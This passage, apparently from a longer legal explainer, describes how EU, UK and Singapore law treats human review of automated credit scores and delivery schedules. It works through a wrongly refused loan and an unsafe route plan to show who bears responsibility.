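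Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee confirm every score. The employee's involvement must be meaningful, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A record of an officer accepting 398 of 400 recommendations, at six seconds each, would be poor evidence of meaningful involvement.

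In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the customer might get no explanation, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated it. The judgment shifts some of the duty to explain toward the agency when its score largely determines the result.

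In February 2025, the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the result.

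Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers have rights when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee took part in the original decision. They can ask for a clear explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit has to tell the consumer about this right. The directive covers consumer loans up to €100,000, so it would not help a bakery owner who borrows for her business. The GDPR might help her if the lender assessed her as an individual.

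The EU's AI Act will add duties about the review itself. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover three of the four conditions for fair accountability in some form. They cover the fourth, time, only if a regulator interprets "support" to include it.

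These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Under EU law, a firm that gives investment advice partly or wholly through an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that the investment suits the client.

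### Britain and Singapore

Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR but loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. It allows most such decisions if the firm informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records.

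The Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that the FCA is not planning AI-specific rules because it considers its existing rules sufficient. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply to banks' models whether or not they use AI. No single text therefore specifies how long a loan officer at a British bank must spend on a file. The bank must work that out from its general duties to treat customers properly and control its risks.

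In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on it. They would set controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that assessment. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence in Singapore, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is.

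### Dispatch and work allocation

No comparable body of law covers the dispatcher's review of a route. Most rules on delivery plans concern their effects on drivers and other road users, and these rules apply equally whether software produced the plan or someone drew it up on paper.

EU rules generally limit lorry drivers to nine hours' driving a day, or ten hours twice a week, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The transport company must organise the work so that drivers can comply. Customers and freight forwarders must also ensure that agreed delivery times fit the limits. In the United States, federal rules forbid a motor carrier to schedule a run that the driver could complete only by speeding. If a schedule breaks these rules, the transport company can't defend it by saying that the optimiser produced it.

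The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. Software that gives the hardest route to the driver who finished fastest last month would probably be high-risk, but software that gives the northern suburbs to whichever van is closest probably would not. The same duties apply to these high-risk systems from December 2027.

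The EU's Platform Work Directive has more detailed rules, but they apply only to digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries to couriers. A platform must have enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it may not punish those people for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. A courier can ask the platform to explain an automated decision and to review it, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. The platform must also assess the systems' risks to workers' safety and must not use them to put undue pressure on workers.

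A haulier that plans routes for its own employees will usually not be a platform in this sense. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and their existing laws differed widely. Since 2021, Spain has presumed that couriers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm, and has required employers in general to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Many other countries had nothing similar. If a country misses the deadline, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so a platform's duties may differ from one country to another.

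Data protection law can fill part of the gap. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement Uber described had been little more than symbolic. Several US states regulate warehouse work quotas. California's law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet.

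The law usually has no rule on human review of demand forecasts or stock orders. If a planner orders 600 cases too many, the wholesaler bears the loss. If the wholesaler fails to supply a customer, their contract determines who pays, and a court will rarely care whether software or a planner chose the number.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a nurse in an EU country that has adopted the Consumer Credit Directive applies for a €12,000 car loan in January 2027. A credit agency's program matches people by name and date of birth and attaches another woman's unpaid debt to the nurse's record. The nurse's estimated default risk rises from 3% to 19%. The bank's software recommends refusal, and a loan officer who has 72 seconds for the case accepts the recommendation.

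| Who | What they could have done |
|---|---|
| Developer of the matching program | Required the address to match as well |
| Credit agency, which sells the score | Tested how often the program confused two people |
| Bank | Compared a sample of scores with original documents |
| Manager of the lending team | Given officers more time and shown them the source of each debt |
| Loan officer | Asked the nurse about the debt |

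The nurse doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the agency failed. She can ask the bank for an explanation and a review, show that the debt isn't hers, and have the agency correct its record. If the bank relies heavily on the agency's score, the SCHUFA judgment gives her rights against the agency too.

If the refusal led her to take a dealer's loan that cost €900 more in interest, she can claim that sum under the GDPR, provided she proves that a breach of the regulation caused the loss. If the bank and the agency are both responsible for the damage, either can be required to pay all of it and then recover the other's share. If the developer wrote the program but never handled her data, its liability will probably depend on its contract with the agency. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation for injuries, damaged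 property and lost data, not for the cost of a refused loan.

None of these rights entitles her to the loan. The bank has to reconsider her application, but it can still refuse for a true and lawful reason.

Within the bank, the officer had the authority to refuse the recommendation and the skill to understand a debt record, but she lacked the time and the information, both of which her manager controlled. If the screen had shown an address in a city where the nurse had never lived, and the officer had been given ten minutes to read it, she would deserve a good part of the blame. As things stand, a warning on her file would not protect the next applicant who shares a name with a debtor.

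### An unsafe schedule

Now suppose an update to the British depot's route software resets every customer's unloading time to six minutes, when the real average is 15. One van has 26 stops and six hours of driving.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h | 6 h |
| Unloading at 26 stops | 2 h 36 min | 6 h 30 min |
| Total | 8 h 36 min | 12 h 30 min |

British rules generally limit a goods van driver to 11 hours on duty in a day. The limit is a fixed constraint in the program, and by the program's own figures the plan is well within the limit. The dispatcher releases the plan, and in the twelfth hour the tired driver hits a cyclist.

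Legal responsibility falls first on the driver. Police can investigate him for careless driving, and working beyond the duty limit is a separate offence. His employer can also commit an offence by causing or permitting the excess hours, as can anyone whose orders he had to follow, which could include the dispatcher.

The cyclist will normally claim against both the driver and the company, since an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work. The company's motor insurer will usually pay. The Health and Safety at Work Act also requires the company to protect employees and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. Senior managers can commit an offence themselves if they consented to the company's breach or it resulted from their neglect.

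The company may try to recover some of the money from the vendor. A court can divide the cost of the injury among those liable according to their responsibility, but the company would first have to show that the vendor was at fault. The software contract may also cap what the vendor pays, sometimes at a year's fees. If the vendor bought the optimiser from another developer, it could face the same difficulties in recovering money from that developer. It remains unclear whether British product liability law, which dates from 1987, covers software supplied on its own.

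The dispatcher's share of the responsibility depends on what he knew. If the update came that afternoon and changed the times without notice, he had six minutes to check eight routes and little reason to doubt them. If drivers had been coming back two hours late for a fortnight and had told him why, he should not have released the plan.

In a third version, the dispatcher reported the late returns to his manager, who told him to keep releasing the routes because customers were complaining about missed deliveries. The manager then knew about the late returns and had the power to change the result. The dispatcher would still have legal duties, since an employee must take reasonable care for other people's safety. A dated message to the manager would help him, but would not have protected the cyclist. The dispatcher has real authority only if he can hold back a van with 26 customers waiting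 and know that the company will support him afterwards.
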